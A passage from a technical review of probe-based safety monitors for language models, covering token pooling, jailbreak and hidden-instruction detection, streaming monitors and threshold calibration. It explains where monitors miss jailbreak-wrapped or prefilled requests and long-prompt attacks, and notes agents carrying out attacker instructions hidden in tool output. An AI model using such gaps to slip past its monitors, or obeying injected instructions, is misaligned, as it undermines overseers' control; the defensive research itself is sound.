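The simplest option is to read only the last prompt token and rely on the model's attention to bring forward whatever matters from earlier tokens. Liu and colleagues prefer this because it works for prompts of any length and needs no combining rule. The layer must be deep enough for attention to have already gathered that information. At a layer that is too early, the last token can do much worse than an average over all tokens. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) trained probes on the starting vectors of a Mamba model, which carry little or no context. On 200 prompts, the last token alone gave an AUROC of 0.718, while averaging over all tokens gave 0.998.

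The other options, such as an average or a maximum, use every token. An attention probe learns how much weight each token should get:

score = Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)(v·hⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)

Here hⱼ is the hidden state of token j, the learned vector q sets the token's weight, and the learned vector v sets its score.

An invented example shows how these rules behave as prompts get longer. A harmful request has 20 tokens that each score 4. Ordinary tokens have independent scores with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The attention probe weights each request token e⁵ (about 148) times as heavily as an ordinary token. The threshold is 0.

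| Rule | Request in a 40-token prompt | Request in 1,000 tokens | Request in a million tokens | Benign prompt of a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.5 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention-weighted average | 4.0 | 2.8 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | about 4 | about 3.9 |
| Highest average over 10 neighbouring tokens | 4 | 4 | 4 | about 0.5 |

In the 1,000-token prompt, the request raises the average by only 0.1, from −1.0 to −0.9, which is too little to trigger the alarm. Attention weighting works at this length but fails at a million tokens, because the small weights on the ordinary tokens add up to far more than the 20 large weights on the request. The maximum is always high when the request is present, but the highest score among a million ordinary tokens is almost as high by chance, so no threshold separates the last two columns well. Averaging over ten neighbouring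 tokens before taking the maximum removes most of this noise and keeps the request's score high. At a threshold of 0 this rule would still flag the long benign prompt, but a threshold of 2 would separate the two cases easily.

### What last-token probes miss

In *Before the Last Token*, an ICML workshop paper, Doda (2026) tested last-token probes on jailbreaks. The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a published two-stage system in which a small classifier first reads the hidden state of the final prompt token. A second component, trained to produce refusals, takes over only if the classifier flags the prompt, so it never acts on harmful requests that the classifier misses.

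The training data contained plain harmful requests and benign prompts, with no jailbreaks. For the test, Doda put new harmful requests inside published jailbreak templates, which gave 900 prompts per model. The benign prompts came from XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous.

| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
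| Wrapped harmful requests | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Safe XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more wrapped requests but would also flag more safe prompts, and the last row shows that safe prompts are already flagged at high rates. A larger probe didn't reliably help. The probe first compresses the hidden state to 64 numbers. When Doda raised this to 1,024, detection of wrapped requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo.

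Doda then applied the same probe to every token of the missed jailbreaks. An exact search located the original request in 35% to 55% of them, depending on the model. In all of these, the probe's score passed the threshold somewhere within the request and fell below it by the last token. On Llama, the score averaged 0.998 at its peak within the request and 0.174 at the last token.

Taking the maximum score over tokens flagged every jailbreak, but it also flagged every safe XSTest prompt. On Llama, the safe prompts' highest scores averaged 0.998, the same as for the harmful requests. The high scores inside the missed jailbreaks are therefore weak evidence that the probe detected harm there. The probe was trained only on final tokens, so its scores on other tokens may mean little.

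A different method did better. Doda fitted two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as switching between a few unobserved states. One learned from the token sequences of plain harmful prompts and the other from those of benign prompts. For a prompt of T tokens, the score is

(1/T) × [log p(sequence | harmful model) − log p(sequence | benign model)]

With a threshold set only on the training data, this score caught 97% to 98% of the wrapped requests and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts. Doda takes this as evidence that the path of the hidden states across the prompt contains the missing information, and presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector.

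Two gaps in the experiment limit that interpretation. It included no benign requests in the same templates, so the score may partly detect the templates. The paper also reports no results for a probe trained on averaged hidden states, which would show whether token order matters. Because the score is divided by T, it is also an average, so a short request in a very long prompt could still have little effect on it.

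### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues studied very long prompts. They tried to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These requests can closely resemble legitimate security questions.

The researchers trained on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short, but the long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made these prompts by combining a request with public code repositories, placing harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Other test sets covered conversations over several turns, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

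The comparison of methods uses a weighted test error, which combines the error rates and counts a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false positive on a benign security question. Each probe's threshold was set to minimise this error on validation data, which came from different sources than the test data. For example, the ordinary test prompts were all about coding, but none of the ordinary validation prompts were.

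#### Pooling designs

The team's new designs first pass each token's hidden state through a small neural network, which outputs a vector y. MultiMax then takes a separate maximum for each of several learned directions, or heads, and adds them up:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. The researchers chose this design for further experiments. The table gives some of their results, where "missed jailbreaks" includes only known jailbreaks.

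| Classifier | Long benign prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 5.35% |
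| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
| Best probe from the automated search | 1.7% | 4.8% | 11.3% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 2.21% |

These results closely match the invented example. The average and the ordinary attention probe miss most long attacks, the pure maximum flags too many benign prompts, and the maximum over short windows does reasonably well on both attacks and benign prompts. The ordinary attention probe flags none of the long benign prompts in Kramár and colleagues' table, although they write that attention probes trigger too often on long prompts.

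Training on long prompts also fixed the attention probe, but it cost 22 times as much because the hidden states no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. The windowed design gets most of the same benefit from short training examples, but it isn't always the best choice. Ordinary attention probes were among the strongest on 12 public datasets where the training and test prompts came from the same source. The selected probe also missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

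#### Automated search

The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far. The search started from an attention probe and tested about 2,500 designs. It produced MultiMax independently. The final design takes both a maximum and a minimum over the tokens. The researchers say the search closed about half the gap in test error between the starting probe and the best possible performance.

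The researchers also report that some early progress probably came from lucky random seeds. In a related search for jailbreaks, the system found prompts so long that they crashed the server, which at first counted as a success. The search for probes also received feedback from some long prompts, which the researchers otherwise reserved for testing, so its results on long prompts are not a fully independent test.

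#### Comparison with language models

In the paper's main table, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both have a lower weighted error than every probe. This contradicts a passage in the paper claiming that a version of the rolling probe outperforms all the language models. The ranking depends on the weight given to missed attacks. When they counted one fifth as much, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The paper's more cautious claim of comparable performance fits both sets of results.

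The researchers also combined the probe with Flash, using the probe's classification when its score was very low or very high and Flash's classification otherwise. This cascade had a lower test error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The researchers plotted the tradeoff between error and cost by varying the thresholds on the test data, so the best point on the curve is somewhat optimistic.

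#### Error bars

The researchers trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This reduced the test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical seed. Moving from the averaged linear probe to the best design reduced the test error by 3.9 points.

When the seeds were resampled, the selected probe beat the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of resamples but beat the automated design in only 51%, so the results don't show which of the top designs is best.

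The error bars for probes show how much the result would change with another 100 seeds on the same test prompts, while those for language models show the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts. Neither interval includes both sources of uncertainty, so the probes' intervals may be too narrow. Some test sets are also small. The false-positive rates on benign security conversations are all multiples of about 1.64%, which implies roughly 61 conversations. The researchers acknowledge that the wide error bars make it hard to recommend a single design.

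### Combining layers

A score can also combine evidence from several layers. Liu and colleagues train a small probe on the last token at each layer, remove layers whose probes respond alike, and feed the remaining outputs into a logistic regression. They report detection accuracy above 94% under adversarial attacks. Sim and Park examine what the extra information from other layers consists of.

Their preprint uses seven safety benchmarks and reads only the last prompt token. At each layer, it measures a margin, a number that says how far the hidden state lies on the safe or the unsafe side. One version of the margin is

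margin = |h − μ_harmful| − |h − μ_harmless|

which is positive when the hidden state h is closer to the harmless average. The second version uses distances to the most similar training prompts, and the third is the score of a logistic regression. Geometry-Lite, their detector, summarises how each margin behaves across the layers in 13 numbers, such as its final value and its total movement toward the unsafe side. A final logistic regression combines the resulting 39 numbers.

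| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means projections from all layers | 0.911 |
| Best single-layer probe | 0.941 |
| Neural network trained on changes between layers | 0.945 |
| Logistic regression scores from all layers | 0.954 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 |

Using more layers doesn't always improve the score, and the projections from all layers did worse than one well-chosen probe. Combining trained scores from each layer raised AUROC by about 0.014. The gain was larger at the low false-positive rates that a product needs. Geometry-Lite caught 7.9 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts than the best single layer at a 3% false-positive rate, and 6.4 points more at 5%.

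Most of this benefit came from how far the margin reached into the unsafe side and how many layers it stayed there. Its changes from layer to layer added little, although they sometimes helped slightly at low false-positive rates on unfamiliar benchmarks. A detector may therefore gain little from modelling the steady rise across layers that *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* describes. Stacking the per-layer logistic regression scores worked about as well as Geometry-Lite and is easier to build.

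Geometry-Lite's advantage was smaller on three harder benchmarks, where its true-positive rate was 4.9 points higher than the best single layer's at a 5% false-positive rate. AUROC fell by about 0.07 for all methods on these benchmarks. Some of that drop may come from BeaverTails, one of the three, because its labels don't fit prompts.

The logistic regression boundaries separated the training mixture more sharply, but when Sim and Park left whole benchmarks out of training, the class averages kept their separation better on the hardest ones. A developer who expects unfamiliar prompts should therefore keep a score based on class averages as a comparison, even if it performs worse on validation data.

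### Scores read while the model writes

A score read at the end of the prompt has to predict what the model will do. Reading the score later adds information from the answer, but part of that answer may already have reached the user.

| When the system reads the score | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the prompt | The system can block the answer before it starts. | The score cannot react to anything in the answer. |
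| After the first few answer tokens | The hidden states can show whether the model has begun to refuse or comply. | The system must delay those tokens or show them unchecked, and harm that begins later is not yet visible. |
| At every answer token | The system can stop an answer that turns harmful partway through. | The user may have seen part of it, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. |
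| At the end of the answer | The score can use the whole exchange. | The system must hold back the whole answer or act after the user has read it. |

#### The first answer tokens

Reading the first answer tokens might help against prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer so that the model continues as if it had already agreed. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposed a probe for this purpose. However, in a note added to the second version, Mitra reports that errors in the evaluation code leave the empirical results unsupported, including those for this probe.

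The note exempts a theoretical argument from the withdrawal. Some defences act only when a hidden state at one layer lies too far from a benign reference region. Such a defence cannot catch an attack that moves the hidden state into that region, even if it checks every token. This is true almost by definition. Whether prefilling attacks move the hidden state there is an empirical question, and the experiments behind Mitra's answer are among those the note withdraws.

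There is little other evidence on the first tokens. In a Dartmouth thesis, Xu used a model's activations from early in its answers to separate harmful requests that it accepted from those that it refused. The AUROC was 0.960, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which falls when many of the flagged cases are false alarms, was only 0.587. The scores therefore ranked the requests well, but an alarm based on them would be less reliable. Xu calls for larger evaluations.

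#### Anticipating harm in a dialogue

*TrajGuard* (Findings of ACL, 2026) monitors hidden states throughout the answer. It reports an average defence rate of 95% across 12 jailbreak attacks, with a false-positive rate below 1.5% and a delay of 5.2 milliseconds per token. *AERIC* (preprint, 2026) aims to raise an alarm before harmful content appears. It focuses on dialogue in which no single phrase is openly harmful, such as polite but dangerous medical advice.

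At each answer token t, AERIC computes three linear scores from one layer of the model. The first, f, estimates whether harmful content will begin soon. The second, c, measures evidence that the answer is safe or supportive. The third, r, compares how far the hidden state has moved from a summary of the prompt with the movement seen in safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts. The system combines them and smooths the result:

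g_t = f_t − αc_t + βr_t

m_t = 0.3g_t + 0.7m_(t−1)

The detector raises an alarm when m reaches the threshold. Adding the second score to the first helped most on a dataset of harmful advice, where it raised the AUROC from 0.687 to 0.843. Adding the third raised it to 0.858. A detector that measures only danger apparently has trouble distinguishing firm but safe advice from harmful advice.

The main comparison is with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate model that classifies text as it appears. The figures are for AERIC on Qwen3 8B, with 95% intervals.

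| Test set | AERIC, AUROC | Qwen3Guard-Stream, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DiaSafety (unsafe dialogue) | 0.714 (0.684–0.743) | 0.683 (0.651–0.713) |
| Harmful Advice | 0.858 (0.822–0.893) | 0.822 (0.783–0.858) |

The intervals overlap on both datasets. More importantly, *AERIC* computes these figures from the value of m at the end of the answer, where the smoothing gives the last ten tokens about 97% of the weight. The comparison therefore shows how well the monitor scores a finished answer and gives little evidence about anticipation.

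A second experiment does test early alarms. On 320 directly worded harmful requests to Qwen3 8B, AERIC raised an alarm within 64 answer tokens in 64% of cases, compared with 11% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. But AERIC's threshold allowed alarms on up to 10% of safe examples in a calibration set, while the other guards used their default settings, so the guards weren't compared at equal false-positive rates. The test also counts alarms on answers that weren't becoming harmful, such as refusals, which a guard that reads the answer would be right not to flag. Because all the prompts were harmful, the test doesn't measure the false-positive rate on new conversations.

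There is better evidence that AERIC takes little computation. It increased the average response time by 2.3%, compared with 79% for Qwen3Guard-Stream and more than 150% for two larger guards that reread the text every eight tokens.

AERIC may not need to read the answer at all for requests like these. Its alarm rate was already 57.5% after eight tokens and rose only to 64% by token 64, so the prompt may have triggered most of the alarms. A developer should compare this kind of monitor with a score read at the end of the prompt, which could stop the same requests before the user sees any of the answer.

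## Setting the alarm threshold and calibrating the score

The logistic regression probe in the two-dimensional example ranks prompts well, with an AUROC of 0.943, but it makes a poor alarm at a strict threshold. Its average scores for harmful and harmless prompts are 2.24 standard deviations apart. To flag only 1% of harmless prompts, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average, which is slightly above the average harmful prompt. The detection rate is therefore

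Φ(2.24 − 2.33) ≈ 0.46

and the alarm misses more than half of the harmful prompts.

### What AUROC leaves open

Two scores with the same AUROC can have very different detection rates at a strict threshold. In the table, harmless scores always have a standard deviation of 1. The spread of the harmful scores varies, and the gap between the averages changes with it to keep the AUROC at 0.943.

| Standard deviation of harmful scores | Gap between averages | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
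|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 0.943 | 13% |
| 1 | 2.24 | 0.943 | 46% |
| 2 | 3.54 | 0.943 | 73% |

An alarm with a strict false-positive limit can catch only the harmful prompts that score above nearly all harmless ones. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that several detectors with high AUROC performed poorly under such limits, and that detectors with similar AUROC differed substantially under them.

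### How rare harm affects an alarm

When harm is rare, most alarms are false even at a low false-positive rate. Suppose the probe from the two-dimensional example scores a million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful.

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 830 | 99,900 | 0.8% |
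| 5% | 72% | 723 | 49,950 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 46% | 464 | 9,990 | 4.4% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 197 | 999 | 16% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, only about 4% of alarms are correct. That may be acceptable for the first stage of a cascade, but not for an alarm that blocks the user.

Small changes in the false-positive rate also matter more when harm is rare. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about phishing filters, simulated an inbox in which 2% of emails were phishing or spam. A stricter threshold on a fine-tuned BERT classifier lowered the false-positive rate from 0.8% to 0.6%. This cut false alarms per 10,000 emails from 83 to 58 and raised the share of alarms that were correct from 71% to 78%, while the detection rate fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

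### Mean plus two standard deviations

The SENTINEL defence uses a quickly computed threshold, two standard deviations above the mean benign score. Chen and colleagues write that this leaves about 97.5% of benign prompts unaffected, close to the 97.7% expected if scores are normally distributed.

Other distributions can have much heavier upper tails. If benign scores follow an exponential distribution, 5.0% of them exceed the threshold. The worst case comes from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution:

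share of scores at least k standard deviations above the mean ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

For k = 2, the limit is 20%. A set of benign prompts reaches this limit if 80% of them score 0 and 20% score 5. The mean is then 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so the threshold is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and 20% of the prompts reach it. Something similar could happen if most benign traffic is everyday chat and the rest is security questions that sound harmful.

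Cantelli's inequality is too loose to replace the assumption of normality. Using it to guarantee a 1% false-positive rate requires a threshold almost ten standard deviations above the mean, which no harmful prompt in the two-dimensional example would realistically reach. A developer who uses the mean and standard deviation to set the threshold should therefore count how many held-out benign prompts exceed it.

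### Counting benign scores

A developer can score a calibration set of benign prompts and set the threshold at an empirical quantile, for example the score that 1% of the prompts exceed. This avoids assuming a distribution for the scores, but it needs many benign prompts because a 1% threshold depends on only the few highest scores.

| Benign calibration prompts | Prompts above the threshold | Observed rate | Upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence |
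|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1.2% |

If the threshold is set so that the observed false-positive rate just meets a target, the true rate is about as likely to be above the target as below it, even with plenty of data. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* with 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each, half of them benign on average. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the observed false-positive rate at or below 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true rate below 5%, and five-fold cross-validation did no better.

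#### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction makes a small correction to the empirical quantile. For a new prompt x and n benign calibration prompts, it computes

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above the score of x) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm if p(x) is at most the target rate α. The reasoning assumes that the new benign prompt and the calibration prompts are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new prompt's score then has the same chance of being the highest, the second highest and so on. With 99 calibration prompts, it has a 1 in 100 chance of being the highest of all 100, so an alarm that goes off only when a score beats all 99 has a false-positive rate of 1% on average.

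This is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. For any one set of 99 prompts, there is a 37% chance that the true rate is above 1%.

Bista and colleagues tested conformal thresholds with a target false-positive rate of 1% on 39,935 emails, using 2,000 legitimate ones for calibration. The language models wrote their suspicion scores as text, rather than the scores being read from activations, but the threshold rules work the same way.

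| Classifier | Ordinary threshold: false positives | Ordinary threshold: detection | Conformal threshold: false positives | Conformal threshold: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The fourfold overshoot for Claude is too large to be chance, because the developers' validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails. Tied scores may be the cause. Claude used only 11 different scores, so many emails share each one, and a rule that flags every email at the chosen quantile flags all the emails with that score. The conformal rule treats a new email as if it ranked last among those tied with it, which pushes the threshold above the group. GPT-4o used ten different scores, and its conformal threshold skipped from a false-positive rate above 1% to one of 0.1%,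 losing a third of its detections. When the researchers averaged three randomised GPT-4o runs per email, the number of different scores rose to 105 and detection reached 73.2% at a 0.5% false-positive rate.

A probe's scores are nearly continuous, so ties should be rare as long as the developer stores the scores before the sigmoid.

### A threshold with a stated confidence

To be 95% confident in one particular threshold, a developer needs the stricter rule that Tong and colleagues and several later studies use. The simplest version sets the threshold at the highest score in the calibration set and flags only prompts that score higher.

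To see how many benign prompts this requires, let t be the score that exactly 5% of all benign prompts exceed. The developer doesn't know t. The chosen threshold is too low only if every calibration score falls below t. Each one does so with probability 0.95, so for m independent prompts the probability of this happening is 0.95^m. In general, for a target rate α and an accepted risk of failure δ,

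(1 − α)^m ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − α), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| Target false-positive rate | Minimum number of independent benign cases, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With fewer cases than the minimum, even the highest calibration score might be too low to serve as the threshold, so this method offers no valid one. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) describes how to avoid this minimum by assuming a parametric model of the data, but the guarantee then depends on that model being right.

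With more cases, the developer can use a lower threshold. If the threshold is the r-th highest calibration score, it is too low only when at most r − 1 calibration scores exceed t. The developer picks the largest r for which this probability is at most δ:

Σ (from i = 0 to r − 1) C(m, i) αⁱ (1 − α)^(m−i) ≤ δ

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of m. The next table applies this to a 1% target on the two-dimensional data. An exact 1% threshold would detect 46% of harmful prompts.

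| Independent benign prompts | Calibration prompts allowed above the threshold | Average true false-positive rate | Detection at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 44% |

The minimum of 299 calibration examples is therefore enough to certify a threshold, but using so few loses about a third of the detections. This loss shrinks as the calibration set grows.

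The four rules compare as follows for a 1% target.

| Rule | Fewest benign cases | What the rule promises |
|---|---|---|
| Mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation | No fixed minimum | The target rate, if the scores follow the assumed distribution |
| Empirical quantile | 100, to observe a rate of 1% | Nothing beyond the rate on the calibration set |
| Conformal threshold | 99 | A rate of at most 1% on average over possible calibration sets |
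| Ranked threshold with a confidence level | 299 | A 95% chance that this threshold's rate is at most 1% |

#### What the guarantee requires

The calibration prompts must be independent. If 299 prompts are rewordings of 30 requests, they provide little more information than 30 prompts. The developer must also keep them out of the probe's training set, because training lowers the scores of the benign examples it uses, and the threshold would then be too low.

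Mislabelled prompts cause the opposite problem, a threshold that is too high. If one of 299 supposedly benign prompts from real traffic is actually harmful, its score may well be the highest and become the threshold. The false-positive rate would stay within its limit, but the alarm would miss most harmful prompts. A developer who calibrates on traffic should therefore read the highest-scoring prompts before setting the threshold.

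The guarantee covers one threshold and benign prompts on average, not every subgroup of users. It no longer holds if the developer tries several thresholds or probes on the same calibration set and keeps the best one, or if the prompts or the model change. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a text-based guardrail flagged none of 192 calibration cases, but in new benign cases it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of another's. Shire and Kim saw a probe's false-positive rate rise from 1.01% to 15.12% after a model update that barely changed its AUROC.

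### Repeated checks

Many systems score a conversation more than once, for example after every message or every few tokens, and one alarm is enough to interrupt the user. If each of n independent checks has a false-positive rate p, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 5%, this is 23% over five checks, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. For p = 1%, it is 9.6% over ten checks and 63% over a hundred.

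Checks on the same conversation are rarely independent. Ten checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, could flag anywhere from 5% of benign conversations, if the checks always agree, to 50%, if their false alarms never coincide. The developer therefore can't work out from the error rate per check alone how often a benign conversation will trigger an alarm. SENTINEL has the same problem because it checks an unfinished answer several times, while the 97.5% figure describes a single comparison with the threshold. Ten independent checks, each with a 2.3% false alarm rate, would interrupt 21% of benign answers. The real figure is probably well below that, because successive checks of the same growing answer are likely to be similar.

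Lowering the false-alarm rate per check reduces detection. To keep the overall false-alarm rate across ten independent checks within 5%, each check needs a rate of about 0.5%. On the two-dimensional data, this lowers the chance of catching a given harmful message from 72% to 37%.

A better method is to take the highest score in each benign calibration conversation and apply the threshold rule to those maxima. This accounts for any correlation between the checks. But each conversation then counts as one case, so a 1% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence requires 299 benign conversations, no matter how many messages they contain.

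#### Risk control for alarms during an answer

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, tests this approach on monitors that follow an answer or conversation as it develops. A safe sequence counts as a false alarm if the monitor flags it at any step. The paper compares two ways to choose the threshold.

Conformal risk control keeps the false-alarm rate within a limit ε on average over possible calibration sets. With n safe calibration sequences, of which the monitor would flag k, it chooses the most sensitive threshold for which

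(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

This is the conformal rule above, applied to whole sequences. The alternative is to compute an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate and require that bound to be at most ε, so that the false-alarm rate stays at or below ε for all but a chosen share of calibration sets. This guarantee is stronger, but the threshold is more conservative and usually requires more calibration data.

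The monitors in the main experiments used scores from other models. For mathematical reasoning, a model trained to judge solutions scored each step. For harmful content, Llama Guard scored conversations with human red-teamers, and a small model fine-tuned on the FineHarm dataset scored harm token by token. Both rules kept false alarms within their limits. Detection depended on the quality of the score. It was close to 100% on FineHarm but below 80% on the red-team conversations, for which Llama Guard had not been specifically trained.

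The simple thresholds also compared well with a more elaborate method that fits a separate statistical model at each step. The elaborate method detected more of the incorrect mathematical solutions, but it detected them later. On average, the simple thresholds raised an alarm about halfway through the solution.

Schirmer and colleagues also tried a signal that takes almost no extra compute, the probability that the monitored model assigned to its least likely token in each step. With a false-alarm limit of around 30%, this signal detected about half of the incorrect solutions, compared with more than 90% for the external judge. They didn't test hidden-state probes, so their results are little evidence of how a trained probe would compare. A 30% limit is also much too high for most products.

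Risk control can limit missed detections instead of false alarms if the developer calibrates on unsafe sequences. Both kinds of guarantee assume that calibration and deployment data are exchangeable. This is plausible for false alarms if the developer samples recent benign traffic, but much less plausible for missed detections, because attackers choose their prompts to get past the monitor and a guarantee based on earlier attacks doesn't apply to a new attack method.

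### Certified thresholds on activation monitors

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a conference paper, applied the ranked threshold rule to activation monitors on four tasks. Each threshold had to keep false alarms within a budget of 5% or 10%, with 95% confidence. The tasks were:

- detecting high-stakes prompts in the data from McKenzie and colleagues;
- predicting whether Llama-3.2 3B will refuse a request;
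- predicting whether an agent built on Qwen2.5 7B will carry out an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a tool's output, using a benchmark called AgentDojo;
- predicting whether a web agent will fail at its task, using ST-WebAgentBench.

Gao compared monitors that read activations, monitors that use only observable information, such as visible text, and monitors that combine both. The table gives results for the combined monitors and some activation monitors.

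| Task and monitor | AUROC | False positives, 5% budget | Detection, 5% budget | False positives, 10% budget | Detection, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts, combined | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusal, combined | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| Hidden instructions, combined | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| Hidden instructions, last-token activation | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
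| Hidden instructions, averaged activation | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| Web-task failure, last-token activation | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

#### High-stakes prompts and refusals

On the high-stakes prompts, the AUROC was 0.957, but detection at the 5% budget was only 64%. Part of the loss comes from the small calibration set. With only 69 benign cases, the threshold had to be the highest calibration score, and the alarm flagged just 0.7% of benign test prompts. At the threshold for the 10% budget, the alarm flagged 2.3% of benign prompts and detection rose to 74%, so a larger calibration set could probably have improved detection within the 5% budget.

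The activations still improved detection. At the 5% budget, the text-only monitor detected 38% of high-stakes prompts, compared with 64% for the combined monitor. For refusals, the figures were 61% and 72%. The gains were smaller at the 10% budget, where the 7.6-percentage-point gain for high-stakes prompts could be due to chance.

In the refusal data, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set. On the remaining 762, the combined monitor had an AUROC of 0.943 and detected 70.7% of refusals at the 5% budget, so the overlap doesn't explain the results.

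Gao also used this task to test whether optimising for AUROC produces the best alarm. Retraining the activation monitor to rank well only at false-positive rates up to 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false positives fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao ran this exploratory analysis after seeing the test results, and a similar attempt for the 5% budget reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. The analysis shows that an alarm can improve while AUROC falls, but not that this training method is reliably better.

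#### Hidden instructions

For the hidden instructions, the agent attempted each case ten times, and Gao set the thresholds using the highest score among the safe attempts in a case. The averaged-activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction at least once. Some of this gap arises because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold has to stay above the highest score from up to ten.

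The other monitors exceeded the 10% false-alarm budget. The last-token activation monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the combined monitor in 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The two sets used different user tasks, and this difference probably affected the scores. The monitor without activations also had a rate of 20.0%, which suggests that the excess isn't specific to monitors that use activations.

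The rates also differ between applications, which the pooled figures don't show. At the 5% budget, every correct detection came from tasks involving Slack, a workplace messaging service. The monitor without activations had a false-positive rate of 14.3% on those tasks, compared with 2.7% overall.

These results depend heavily on the decision to treat ten attempts as one case. When Gao instead used one attempt per case and repeated the analysis for each of the ten attempts, only four analyses had enough benign cases to set a 5% threshold. At the 10% budget, the combined monitor's detection rate ranged from 0% to 95.7%. The study also had slightly fewer unsafe cases than the 40 Gao had required in advance. It is therefore better evidence that a threshold can fail than of how often activation monitors fail on this kind of task.

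#### Too few cases for a threshold

The web-agent test produced no threshold because its calibration set had only 23 independent benign cases. A 5% limit on the false-alarm rate requires 59 cases, and a 10% limit requires 29. Setting the threshold at the highest of the 23 scores would have supported a limit of only 12.2%, with 95% confidence.

A large number of scores doesn't solve this problem. The web-agent test set contained 2,237 scored steps, but they came from repeated runs of a small number of task templates, and only 28 templates included benign cases. With no valid threshold, the monitor never raises an alarm, so its false-positive rate is automatically zero. Gao reports this as an abstention, not a success, and concludes that none of the four tasks supports a claim that the alarm is valid.

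### Turning the score into a probability

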